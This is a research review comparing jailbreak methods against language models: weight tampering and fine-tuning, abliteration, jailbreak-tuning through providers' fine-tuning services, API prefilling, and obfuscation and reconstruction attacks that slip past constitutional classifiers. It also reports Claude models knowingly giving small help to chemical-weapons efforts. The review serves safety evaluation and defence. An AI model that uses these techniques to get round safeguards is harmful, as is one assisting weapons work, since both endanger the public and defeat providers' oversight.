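(drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A perfect score is 1. The best method, representation rerouting, trains the model so that hazardous topics no longer produce their usual internal states. It cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point, so its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

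Five of the attacks changed only the input. Three were automated searches for adversarial strings, including the suffix method of Zou and colleagues, one used a second language model to keep revising the string, and one was a prompt written by a person. The six tampering attacks were perturbing the embeddings, perturbing an inner layer, pruning (deleting the weights that matter least), fine-tuning on general text, fine-tuning on biology text with LoRA, and fine-tuning all the weights on biology text. Each attack had to work for any question, so that a success would show that the model knew the answer rather than that the attack had forced it.

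This is how the model with the best unlearning score did on WMDP-Bio:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Original model, before unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 70% |

An evaluator who used only the five input attacks would conclude that the knowledge was almost gone, but tampering recovered nearly all of it. If somebody later invented a prompt that raised the score to 50%, the result would surprise that evaluator, but not one who had tampered with the model and seen it reach 66%.

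The gap was at least 23 points for every method that kept the model fluent. On the original Llama model, nothing had been suppressed, so tampering had little to recover, and the best input attack did slightly better than the best tampering attack (75% against 71%).

The stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Some team members who work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then ran a private input attack that the rest of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. This second result is better evidence for the view, because nobody could have chosen the tampering attacks to beat the private one.

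Fine-tuning also worked quickly. Che and colleagues report that it undid every unlearning method that preserved general ability, recovering more than 30 points of accuracy within 16 training steps. The 16-step limit may not apply to every run, since an appendix lists a few of 25 or 50 steps. A single step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR, the tamper-resistant training method, was the exception to the general pattern. It held up against eight of nine fine-tuning attacks but left the model barely able to write fluently.

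Fine-tuning on biology papers shows what a model kept after unlearning only if the fine-tuning doesn't teach the missing knowledge. The single-step run largely meets this condition, because it used biology text without the hazardous material and one step teaches very little. The knowledge must have been mostly intact, and unlearning had only made it hard to reach.

### Do the attacks exploit the same weakness?

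If tampering attacks and input attacks had nothing in common, there would be less reason to trust a high success rate in a tampering test as a guide to prompts. Che and colleagues therefore built a table of attack success, with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and looked for patterns using principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of columns that account for most of the variation. Three components explained 89% of the variation, and the researchers took this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

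The figure is less impressive than it sounds because the success rates of the input attacks correlated with each other at between 0.78 and 0.97, so five of the eleven columns contain much the same information and would fit into few components anyway. Tampering attacks correlated more weakly, both with input attacks and with each other, and the first component mainly separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks from the rest. The team also takes these weaker correlations as evidence that tampering probes a model through different mechanisms. The two readings are compatible if the attacks overlap only in part, which fits the finding by Leong and colleagues that even two fine-tuning attacks can damage different parts of a model.

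The milder tampering attacks (perturbations, pruning and fine-tuning on general text) best predicted the success of input attacks. Fine-tuning on biology gave the high estimates. An evaluator who wants to rank models by how vulnerable they are to prompts may therefore need different attacks from one who wants a cautious upper estimate.

Tampering results also helped to predict how well the strongest input attack would work. When the researchers predicted its success from the results of four attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of input attacks, which other input attacks predicted best.

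### Where the bound is weak

Che and colleagues acknowledge that every model in these experiments derives from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of the 65 models, 64 are snapshots from just eight training runs. The team says that its data points are not independent and does not use its p-values for formal tests. A count of 64 out of 65 is therefore closer to eight or nine separate observations than to 65.

Their experiment on refusals gave more mixed results. They ran the same kinds of attack on nine existing variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of which were meant to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on every model except one that its developer had trained to comply with anything. But the success of tampering didn't clearly correlate with the success of input attacks. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only nine models. That is reasonable, but it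 leaves the claim about prediction dependent on the unlearning experiments. Three components explained 96% of the variation here, but nine models can produce at most eight components.

The bound also failed to hold against Cascade, a stronger, private attack from Haize Labs that uses several turns of conversation. The success of single-message tampering attacks correlated with Cascade's success but did not tend to exceed it. This is the most serious problem for the view, since the purpose of the test is to anticipate prompts better than the ones the evaluator has. The tampering attacks might have succeeded more often than Cascade if they too had used several turns, but a real evaluator might also test only single messages.

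A tampering result for one task is a poor guide to the result for another. The amount by which tampering raised a model's WMDP-Bio score only weakly predicted its result on the UK AI Security Institute's own test of dangerous biological ability, after allowing for how well the two tests already agreed.

The study also left out prefilling, so it doesn't show that tampering sets an upper bound on the success of prefill attacks. One of the nine refusal models had been trained to refuse after a harmful opening, and a prefill would have been the obvious way to test it. Anyone with the weights can combine tampering with prefilling, and abliteration with a prefill succeeded far more often than abliteration alone on the three-billion-parameter Llama that Kuo and colleagues tested. A cautious estimate would therefore have to include both attacks together.

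An estimate can also be too cautious to be useful. If a few steps of fine-tuning break every model, the test can't distinguish a hosted model that resists nearly all prompts from one that fails on the first. The provider of a hosted model with no fine-tuning service might reasonably care more about the 28% in the table than the 66%. The tampering result does show that the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, so its safety depends on nobody finding the right prompt and on the weights not leaking.

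### A tampering test is only as strict as the attack

Abliteration is an easy tampering attack to run, but it often does worse than prompts. Arditi and colleagues compared it with other attacks on 159 harmful HarmBench requests. On the three sizes of Llama-2, abliteration succeeded 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4% of the time, compared with 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0% for adversarial suffixes built separately for each request. The test kept Llama-2's default system prompt, which an attacker with the weights can drop. Without it, abliteration succeeded 79.9%, 61.0% and 62.9% of the time. An evaluator who followed the standard setup would have ranked the two attacks wrongly, at least for attackers who can remove the system prompt. On the Qwen models, where the system prompt made little difference, abliteration succeeded about as often as the suffixes.

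Abliteration may also fall short because a model can have more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients to search for directions instead of subtracting averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found regions of up to five dimensions, which they call concept cones, in which every direction they sampled controls refusal to some degree. The weakest directions in the cones became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

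They then asked whether these directions are separate. Removing one direction weakened another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles, because the model's layers mix them. They therefore applied a stricter test, in which removing one direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and still found several that passed. On the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing four or more such directions together worked better than removing the single direction from the averages.

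Researchers have since found that removing one direction does not stop every kind of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from refusals of hate speech to refusals of questions that lack the information needed for an answer. Many of the directions were far apart, but adding any of them to the model's activations had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests alike. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more detail. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human.

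More recent work broadly agrees. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identifies separate directions for refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing on safety grounds, and finds that the choice between them influences the reason a model gives. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the smallest number of directions that reliably controls each behaviour. One was enough for safety refusals, though several different ones worked about equally well, and even five were not enough for refusals in general. The original claim therefore holds for safety refusals, which matter most here, but "a single direction" means that one is sufficient, not that only one exists.

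This research also gives the best evidence that prompts and tampering act on the same parts of a model. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction as the model processes the text. Wollschläger and colleagues built suffixes to suppress one of their independent directions, and these succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself.

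Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, offer an explanation for why simple ablation falls short. They treat refusal as the verdict of a linear probe, a classifier that gives an activation h the score

φ(h) = w · h + b

where w is a direction and b is a constant. The probe predicts a refusal if the score is positive and an answer if it is negative. Removing the refusal direction turns out to be the same as moving the activation the shortest distance that brings the score to zero, which is the boundary between the two. An activation with a score of 3 ends up at 0, where the probe is undecided. Their attack pushes the activation past the boundary into the region where the model answers.

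They tested it on 15 models with HarmBench requests. These four show how much the choice of attack matters:

| Model | Removing the refusal direction | Better of two prompt attacks | Pushing past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8% | 57.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35.8% | 69.2% | 98.1% |
| Mistral-7B with representation rerouting | 8.8% | 1.6% | 83.0% |

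Simple ablation scored more than eight points below a prompt attack on five of the nine models tested with both. The stronger attack scored higher than the prompt attacks on all nine, although its lead on two was only about one point, within measurement error. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, simple ablation succeeded on 0.6% of requests and the stronger attack on 95.6%, so an evaluator who had tried only simple ablation would have judged the model almost immune to tampering.

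The comparison slightly favours the new attack. Piras and colleagues tuned it for each model on a separate set of HarmBench requests, but their main results use the other attacks' default settings. When they also tuned the competing tampering methods on four models, their attack still did better, averaging 91% against 80% for the best of them. They also warn that constant steering can make a model worse at ordinary tasks.

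They report 1.8% for ablation on Llama-2-7B, whereas Arditi and colleagues got 22.6% on the same benchmark, or 79.9% without the system prompt. Such large differences for the same attack on the same model suggest that a low tampering score is weak evidence of robustness unless the evaluator has also tried stronger attacks and other setups.

### Fine-tuning through a provider's own service

For a provider that sells fine-tuning, tampering is a real threat as well as a stress test. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) examined the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the researchers work at FAR.AI, which also produced the prefill study by Struppek and colleagues.

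*Jailbreak-tuning* combines an attack on the weights with one on the input. The attacker adds jailbreak text to the harmful examples used for fine-tuning, which trains the model to comply with requests that contain that text, and then includes the same text in each request. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosts the Claude model, screened customers' training data, but the screening didn't stop the attack. Google's Vertex AI service had no such screening.

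The team scored answers to 60 harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 for a refusal or a useless answer and 1 for a specific and convincing one. Jailbreak-tuning with text that exploits the model's tendency to be helpful was the strongest method on nearly every model and scored 0.8 or more. Several strong prompt attacks on models that had not been fine-tuned scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others. Che and colleagues would predict this ranking, and it comes from larger models of several families, so it partly makes up for their reliance on one small Llama.

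Combining the two kinds of attack raised GPT-4o's score from about 0.35, with plain harmful fine-tuning, to 0.7 or more. The combined attack added an innocent instruction about writing style, both in training and in each request. The effect was inconsistent on the small open models, and Murphy and colleagues don't know why it occurs. Still, a provider who tests a fine-tuned model only with plain harmful requests could miss most of the damage, because some of it appears only when the request contains the right words.

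Jailbreaks that were stronger as plain prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning. If this holds up, a provider could use prompt tests, which take little compute, to find the jailbreaks that would be most harmful in fine-tuning, and defences against one attack might help against the other. The researchers caution that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that work well as prompts alone.

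Fine-tuning also helps an attacker because it seems to do less harm to the model's abilities. Jailbreak prompts that make a model more willing to comply often make its answers worse. After jailbreak-tuning, three of four OpenAI models scored about as well as before on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. StrongREJECT doesn't check whether harmful answers are correct, though, so the evidence that dangerous abilities survive is indirect. The study also covers only question answering, not models that carry out tasks on their own.

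These models are no longer the strongest, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so the scores are weak evidence of what a customer could do today. Murphy and colleagues also give advice that depends less on the models tested. They advise companies to treat the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of a second one that is equally capable and has no safeguards, and to test before release whether that second model could cause severe harm. Once it is clear that fine-tuning can remove the refusals, a company learns very little from measuring how often a model refuses, and a tampering test is more useful for measuring what the model can do when it no longer refuses.

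## The view that the provider's interface and filters decide for hosted models

The provider of a hosted model decides which text reaches the model and which answers reach the customer. On one view, these decisions matter more than how well the model itself refuses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic come closest to stating this view in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They study *classifiers*, external filters that are themselves models. In one experiment they compared two sets of classifiers that guarded different Claude models. They thought the difference in models hardly mattered, because Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the whole system's robustness depends mostly on that of its classifiers.

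That claim covers only filters. Narrower remarks support the importance of the interface, meaning the rules on what a customer's software may send. One is Vega and colleagues' point about applications that let users write only in their own turn. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report on a model released in February 2026, calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models".

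### How people jailbreak hosted models

People still write many input-based jailbreaks by hand. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack a guarded Claude model and asked them about their methods. Some steered a harmless conversation step by step towards a harmful request. Others used role play, gave the model examples to copy, encoded the request, put it in an image, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

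A second language model can write the jailbreak prompt instead. In a method called PAIR, an attacking model writes a prompt, reads the target's answer and revises the prompt. Another method, ReNeLLM, rewords the request and sets it in an invented scenario. *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of both methods on six hosted models, using 520 requests from AdvBench. According to a model that judged the answers, PAIR succeeded 12% to 51% of the time and ReNeLLM 38% to 90%. Both methods succeeded least often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and most often against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

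An attacker can also keep trying. Anthropic's system card compares the results of one attempt and 200, but for *prompt injection* rather than jailbreaks. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. The attacker can still use only text, so the results are a reasonable guide to the effect of persistence. Shade, a program from the company Gray Swan, wrote the attacks and adapted them based on what had worked. The figures below are for models that reason before they answer.

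| Model and task | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 1 attempt, with extra safeguards | 200 attempts, with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding | 18.3% | 70.0% | 1.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, operating a computer | 41.8% | 92.9% | 25.2% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |

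On the computer tasks, a single-attempt test would have badly understated what a persistent attacker could do. However, the 200-attempt figures for these tasks are imprecise. They are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so the test probably had only about 14 goals, and one more success would raise a figure by about seven percentage points.

The coding results count against the view that outside systems matter most. Across 200 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 with the extra safeguards failed on a quarter of the goals, while Opus 4.6 without them failed on none. Anthropic's web browsing tests, which allowed ten attempts and ran the models without extended reasoning, fit the view better. In those tests, the safeguards cut successful attacks on Sonnet 4.5 from 49.4% of scenarios to 2.1%, slightly below the 2.8% for Opus 4.6 without safeguards. So a weaker model with good safeguards can match a stronger model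 without them on some tasks but not others.

The same card reports that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were unusually easy to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. In some cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API showed that hosting alone doesn't protect a model.

### Prefilling through an API

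Li and colleagues tried two ways of prefilling through an API. In *static prefilling*, every answer gets the same stock opening. In *optimised prefilling*, a second model writes the opening and keeps improving it:

pᵢ₊₁ = A(q, pᵢ, rᵢ)

Here q is the harmful request, pᵢ is the current prefill, rᵢ is the target's last answer and A is the attacking model. A judge model checks each new answer, and the loop stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds. This is much like PAIR, except that the attacker revises the start of the answer instead of the question.

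The table gives success rates according to the judge model.

| Target model | ReNeLLM, no prefill | Static prefill | Optimised prefill | ReNeLLM with optimised prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.5% | 57.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.4% | 48.7% | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 72.9% | 36.5% | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.6% | 91.0% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
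| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 85.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.7% | 12.1% | 22.7% | 76.9% |

Li and colleagues also ran a control in which they asked for a particular opening in the user's message instead of writing it into the answer. This worked on at most 1.2% of requests on any of the six models. On DeepSeek V3 it worked on 0.6%, compared with 57.1% for the static prefill. A prefill on an unrelated subject worked on only 1.2% to 7.9% of requests. So the attack needs both a suitable opening and an interface that lets the attacker write it into the assistant's turn, which a provider can choose not to offer.

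The last column of the table suggests how much a provider would gain by disabling prefilling. Without it, the success rate of the best attack would have fallen from 76.9% to 37.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 99.7% to 81.5% on DeepSeek V3. Even against the most resistant of the six models, a prompt attack would still work on more than a third of requests.

The figures for the optimised attack are slightly inflated, because it gets several tries at each request and the static prefill gets one. Li and colleagues report a second measure, which looks for fixed strings in the answer. They describe it as consistently higher than the judge's figures, but for the static prefill on Gemini 2.0 Pro it was lower, at 28.7% against 36.5%. The judge's figures seem safer to use. The models are also old by now, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its API in February 2026.

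Claude's answers under the optimised attack often stopped after a few words. Li and colleagues suspected that a filter outside the model was cutting them off. If they were right, the low Claude figures partly reflect that filter, and outsiders cannot tell how much the model's own refusals contributed.

### Which providers accept a prefilled answer

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that, starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, the API returns an error if a request ends with a prefill (a partial answer). Earlier models still accept prefills. The reason Anthropic gives there is that its models have become more capable and better at following instructions, so most tasks that used prefilling no longer need it. The system card mentions misuse right after announcing the change but does not give it as the reason.

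The guide also explains how to replace each common use of prefilling. One use was getting around unnecessary refusals, which applies the attacker's technique to a harmless request. Anthropic advises dropping the prefill and wording the request clearly, because Claude is now better at refusing only when it should.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that the company is phasing out its older models. Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on October 7, 2026, can return an error for a prefill, whereas its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, accepted one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also predates the change, leaves the API on November 30, 2026. Even on the older models, Anthropic did not support prefilling together with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

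| Provider | Does it accept a prefilled answer? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, from the Claude 4.6 models on; yes, for earlier models that remain available | Its documentation |
| DeepSeek | Yes, as a beta feature | Its documentation |
| Mistral | Yes | Its documentation |
| Groq | Yes, for every text model it hosts | Its documentation |
| Google | Yes, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 2026 | Prefill tests by Brůna and colleagues |
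| OpenAI | Not for models after GPT-3.5 Turbo, as of early 2025 | Li and colleagues |

The entries for Google and OpenAI come from researchers and may not hold for every model or for later dates.

An attacker can still fake the earlier part of a conversation on Anthropic's API. The error applies only to the last message, so a caller can invent a history in which Claude has already cooperated with harmful requests and then ask for more. Anthropic calls this a *full-turn prefill attack*. Unlike in ordinary prefilling, the model chooses the first word of its new answer and can still refuse. According to the system card, Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to this attack, though less so than other models.

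Anthropic later restricted changes to conversation histories on its newest models. The stated aim in its *Preserved thinking* is to hinder *distillation*, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted *thinking block*, which the customer sends back with the next message. By editing the conversation before that block, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before the block are unchanged. If they have changed, it returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 on four slightly older models. Anthropic did not introduce the check to stop faked histories,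 and a history invented from scratch, with no thinking blocks, would presumably pass.

Other API settings affect attacks too. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer changes the default sampling settings, so customers can't use Qi and colleagues' attack, which asked the same question under many sampling settings. On Claude Opus 5.5, customers can't turn off the reasoning stage, so they can't skip it as Struppek and colleagues did with GPT-OSS.

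### How the filters work

Sharma and colleagues began with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. On chemical weapons, for example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers of every kind. The team then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples to make them more varied, and used them to train two classifiers.

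The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If zₜ is its raw score after t tokens, the system stops the answer at the first t for which

σ(zₜ) > c

where σ is the sigmoid function and c is a threshold that the provider chooses. A low threshold stops more attacks and more innocent answers. The check doesn't depend on how the attacker got the model to write the text, so in principle it applies to prefilled answers as well as to jailbroken ones.

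The filters were mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a field. A non-expert trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers at many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which overstates the filters' protection, since a trick that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones.

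### What the filters stopped, and what they cost

Sharma and colleagues tested their first version in a bounty contest. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participants mostly reworded questions to sound harmless, or drew out very long answers that earned points from the automated grader.

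One report seemed to show success on all ten, but the team found that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A provider that relies on filters therefore also has to test the code that acts on their results.

The contest result applies to a filter too strict for commercial use. The team had tuned it for protection, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The team then built a lighter version that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. They tested this version only with automated attacks, on questions about chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them.

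Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer separately, and Cunningham and colleagues rely on this evidence. Sharma's team ran a random 10% of the contest prompts against versions of the system with increasing protection.

| Protection | Share of contest prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
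| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training accounts for two of the roughly sixteen points and the classifiers for nearly all the rest. However, people in a jailbreak contest send few plain harmful requests, the kind refusal training stops best. Many also reworded their questions so heavily that even the model without safety training gave nothing harmful. The comparison therefore supports the view for determined attackers but is weaker evidence about ordinary users.

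### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the pair of classifiers. In a *reconstruction attack*, the attacker scatters a harmful request through a long harmless text and has the model reassemble it, so the input classifier doesn't detect it. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the model answers in a disguised form, such as riddles, that makes sense only to someone who has read the request. The output classifier isn't given the request, so it can't interpret the answer.

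These disguises make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The researchers worried about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests somebody could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

Their main change was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. To reduce the cost, they later put a cheap screening step in front of it, so that the expensive classifier reads only the exchanges that look suspicious. In the final version, the screening step is a probe on the guarded model's own activations. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier reads it too, and the system combines the two scores:

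z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone.

Paid testers tried to jailbreak four systems into answering eight weapons questions. The table counts *high-risk* jailbreaks, which got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

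| System | Relative computing cost | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

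The clearest result is the drop in compute. The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a split at least as favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The size of the improvement in false refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

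In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions in this detail. Bounty testers found none for the third system in the table either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore only moderate evidence that a filter will hold against experts. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system.

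Anthropic now runs filters of this kind on models it sells. The company says Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, screens both requests and answers as they are generated. Claude Opus 5.5 has classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. When a classifier blocks a request, the API reports a refusal and names the policy area, and the customer's software can send the request to a different model.

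Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that it refuses before any output in three categories, including biology, because it measures few false positives there. Cybersecurity is not among the three, probably because the classifier for it still blocks a fair number of legitimate requests.

The filters also cover only certain subjects. Anthropic's documented refusal categories include biology, cybersecurity and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. For a request about fraud, for example, the model's own refusal is probably still the main barrier. The view that filters decide the outcome is therefore strongest for the few subjects they cover.

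Providers can also control who uses a model. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as the publicly available Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to verified organisations. Companies that resell access can now tell Anthropic which of their customers sent each request, so Anthropic can restrict an abusive customer without cutting off the reseller. This doesn't prevent a first attempt, but it could make repeated attempts riskier for an attacker.

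### Public weights and customers who fine-tune

These safeguards don't protect a model once its weights are public. The classifiers and the rule against prefills both run on the provider's servers, so neither comes with the weights. Even a probe that reads the model's activations is an extra step in the software, which the user can leave out.

Without the provider's interface and filters, only the refusals the developer trained into the model remain. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, 86% of jailbreak attempts worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its classifiers. Anyone who obtained that model's weights would face only that level of protection, even before any prefilling or tampering.

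When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the model runs on the provider's computers. The customer can weaken the model's refusals but can't retrain the provider's classifiers, which still check every request and answer. These classifiers are therefore more useful than screening the training data, which did not stop jailbreak-tuning at OpenAI or Amazon. But they cover only certain subjects, and fine-tuning can remove refusals on all the others.

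Fine-tuning may also make it easier for a customer to get past the filters. Claude Opus 4 lost much of its ability when it followed instructions in a prompt to disguise its answers, and training might teach a model to write in the same disguise with less loss. An exchange classifier checks the conversation but not the training file, so it could miss a code that the model learned there. Fine-tuning also changes the activations that the probe reads. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the standard model's activations, so it is unclear whether it would still work on a fine-tuned model. The harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues studied survived light fine-tuning, which suggests that a probe could too, but they tested small open models and a different kind of detector.

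## Which attack succeeds most often

When researchers have run several attacks on the same model, weight tampering has usually succeeded most often, and prefilling has usually succeeded more often than an optimised suffix. In Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful fine-tuning succeeded 88.9% of the time, a 40-token prefill 57.0% and an optimised suffix 36.5%. This order doesn't hold for every model. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a public jailbreak prompt did as well as a prefill, and on GPT-OSS-20B, simply removing the refusal direction almost never worked. The order can also change with the number of tries each attack gets, which varies widely within many comparisons.

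### Prefills against optimised suffixes

*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) compared prefills with the suffix search of Zou and colleagues on three small open-weight models. The study used the first 100 requests in AdvBench, ran a separate suffix search for each, and let the model answer once per attack. A short program wrote three prefills for each request, each opening the answer in a different way.

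| Model | Best single prefill | Any of the three prefills |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 21% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 75% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 99% |

Even the weakest of the three prefills succeeded more often than the suffixes on every model. On Gemma and Llama, the suffixes succeeded about as often as plain requests, which the models refused more than 93% of the time. Qwen refused plain requests most often but was also the most vulnerable to prefills, so testing only plain requests would have wrongly suggested it was the safest. Small formatting changes also made a large difference. On Qwen, the standard prefill succeeded 61% of the time and a slightly reformatted version succeeded 98% of the time.

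The suffix attack may have been unusually weak. Published success rates for this search on Llama-2-7B alone range from 23.7% to 88%, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis place their own version at the low end. Their program stopped a search after 100 steps without improvement, which may have prevented some successes. They also relied on one automated judge and checked only some of its verdicts by hand. The prefills succeeded so much more often on Llama and Qwen that they would probably have beaten a better suffix search too, but the size of the gap isn't reliable.

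The team also tried a hybrid, which optimises a string placed at the start of the model's answer instead of at the end of the question. They tuned it on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. Its success rate was 31% on Gemma, higher than the three prefills together, and 71% on Llama. On both Llama and Qwen, it succeeded less often than the best prefill. Building the hybrid strings took about 119 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, while the whole prefill experiment, including the judging, took about seven. The ordinary suffix search took about 64 hours for 300 searches, or 13 minutes each. An attacker has little reason to run the optimisation unless the target resists prefills as well as Gemma does.

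Gemma often began a harmful answer and then went back to refusing, sometimes in the middle of an incoherent reply. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suspect that this is why it did better than the other models.

### Prefilled models against models with edited weights

Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove its refusals, on three large models. They sent each ClearHarm request five times, without a prefill, to abliterated versions of the models. They describe the results as roughly equal to those of prefilling when the attacker can use all 23 prefill strategies, but this compares five tries per request for abliteration with 115 for prefilling.

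| Model | Edited weights, 5 tries | Best single prefill strategy, 5 tries | All prefill strategies, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | about 90% | 97.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (prefills skip its reasoning) | 98.3% | over 90% | 100% |

With five tries each, editing the weights of Qwen3-Next Thinking beat prefilling by 46 percentage points. Edited weights were also several points ahead on GPT-OSS-120B, and the two attacks were about level on Qwen3-Next Instruct. These comparisons assume that one success in five runs was enough for the edited models, as it was for the prefills. The middle column favors prefilling, because the team chose the best strategy using the same requests on which they report its success. However, a prefill written for Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 83.8% when it also cut the reasoning short, slightly above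 the edited weights, so an attacker who studies the model first can make up much of the difference.

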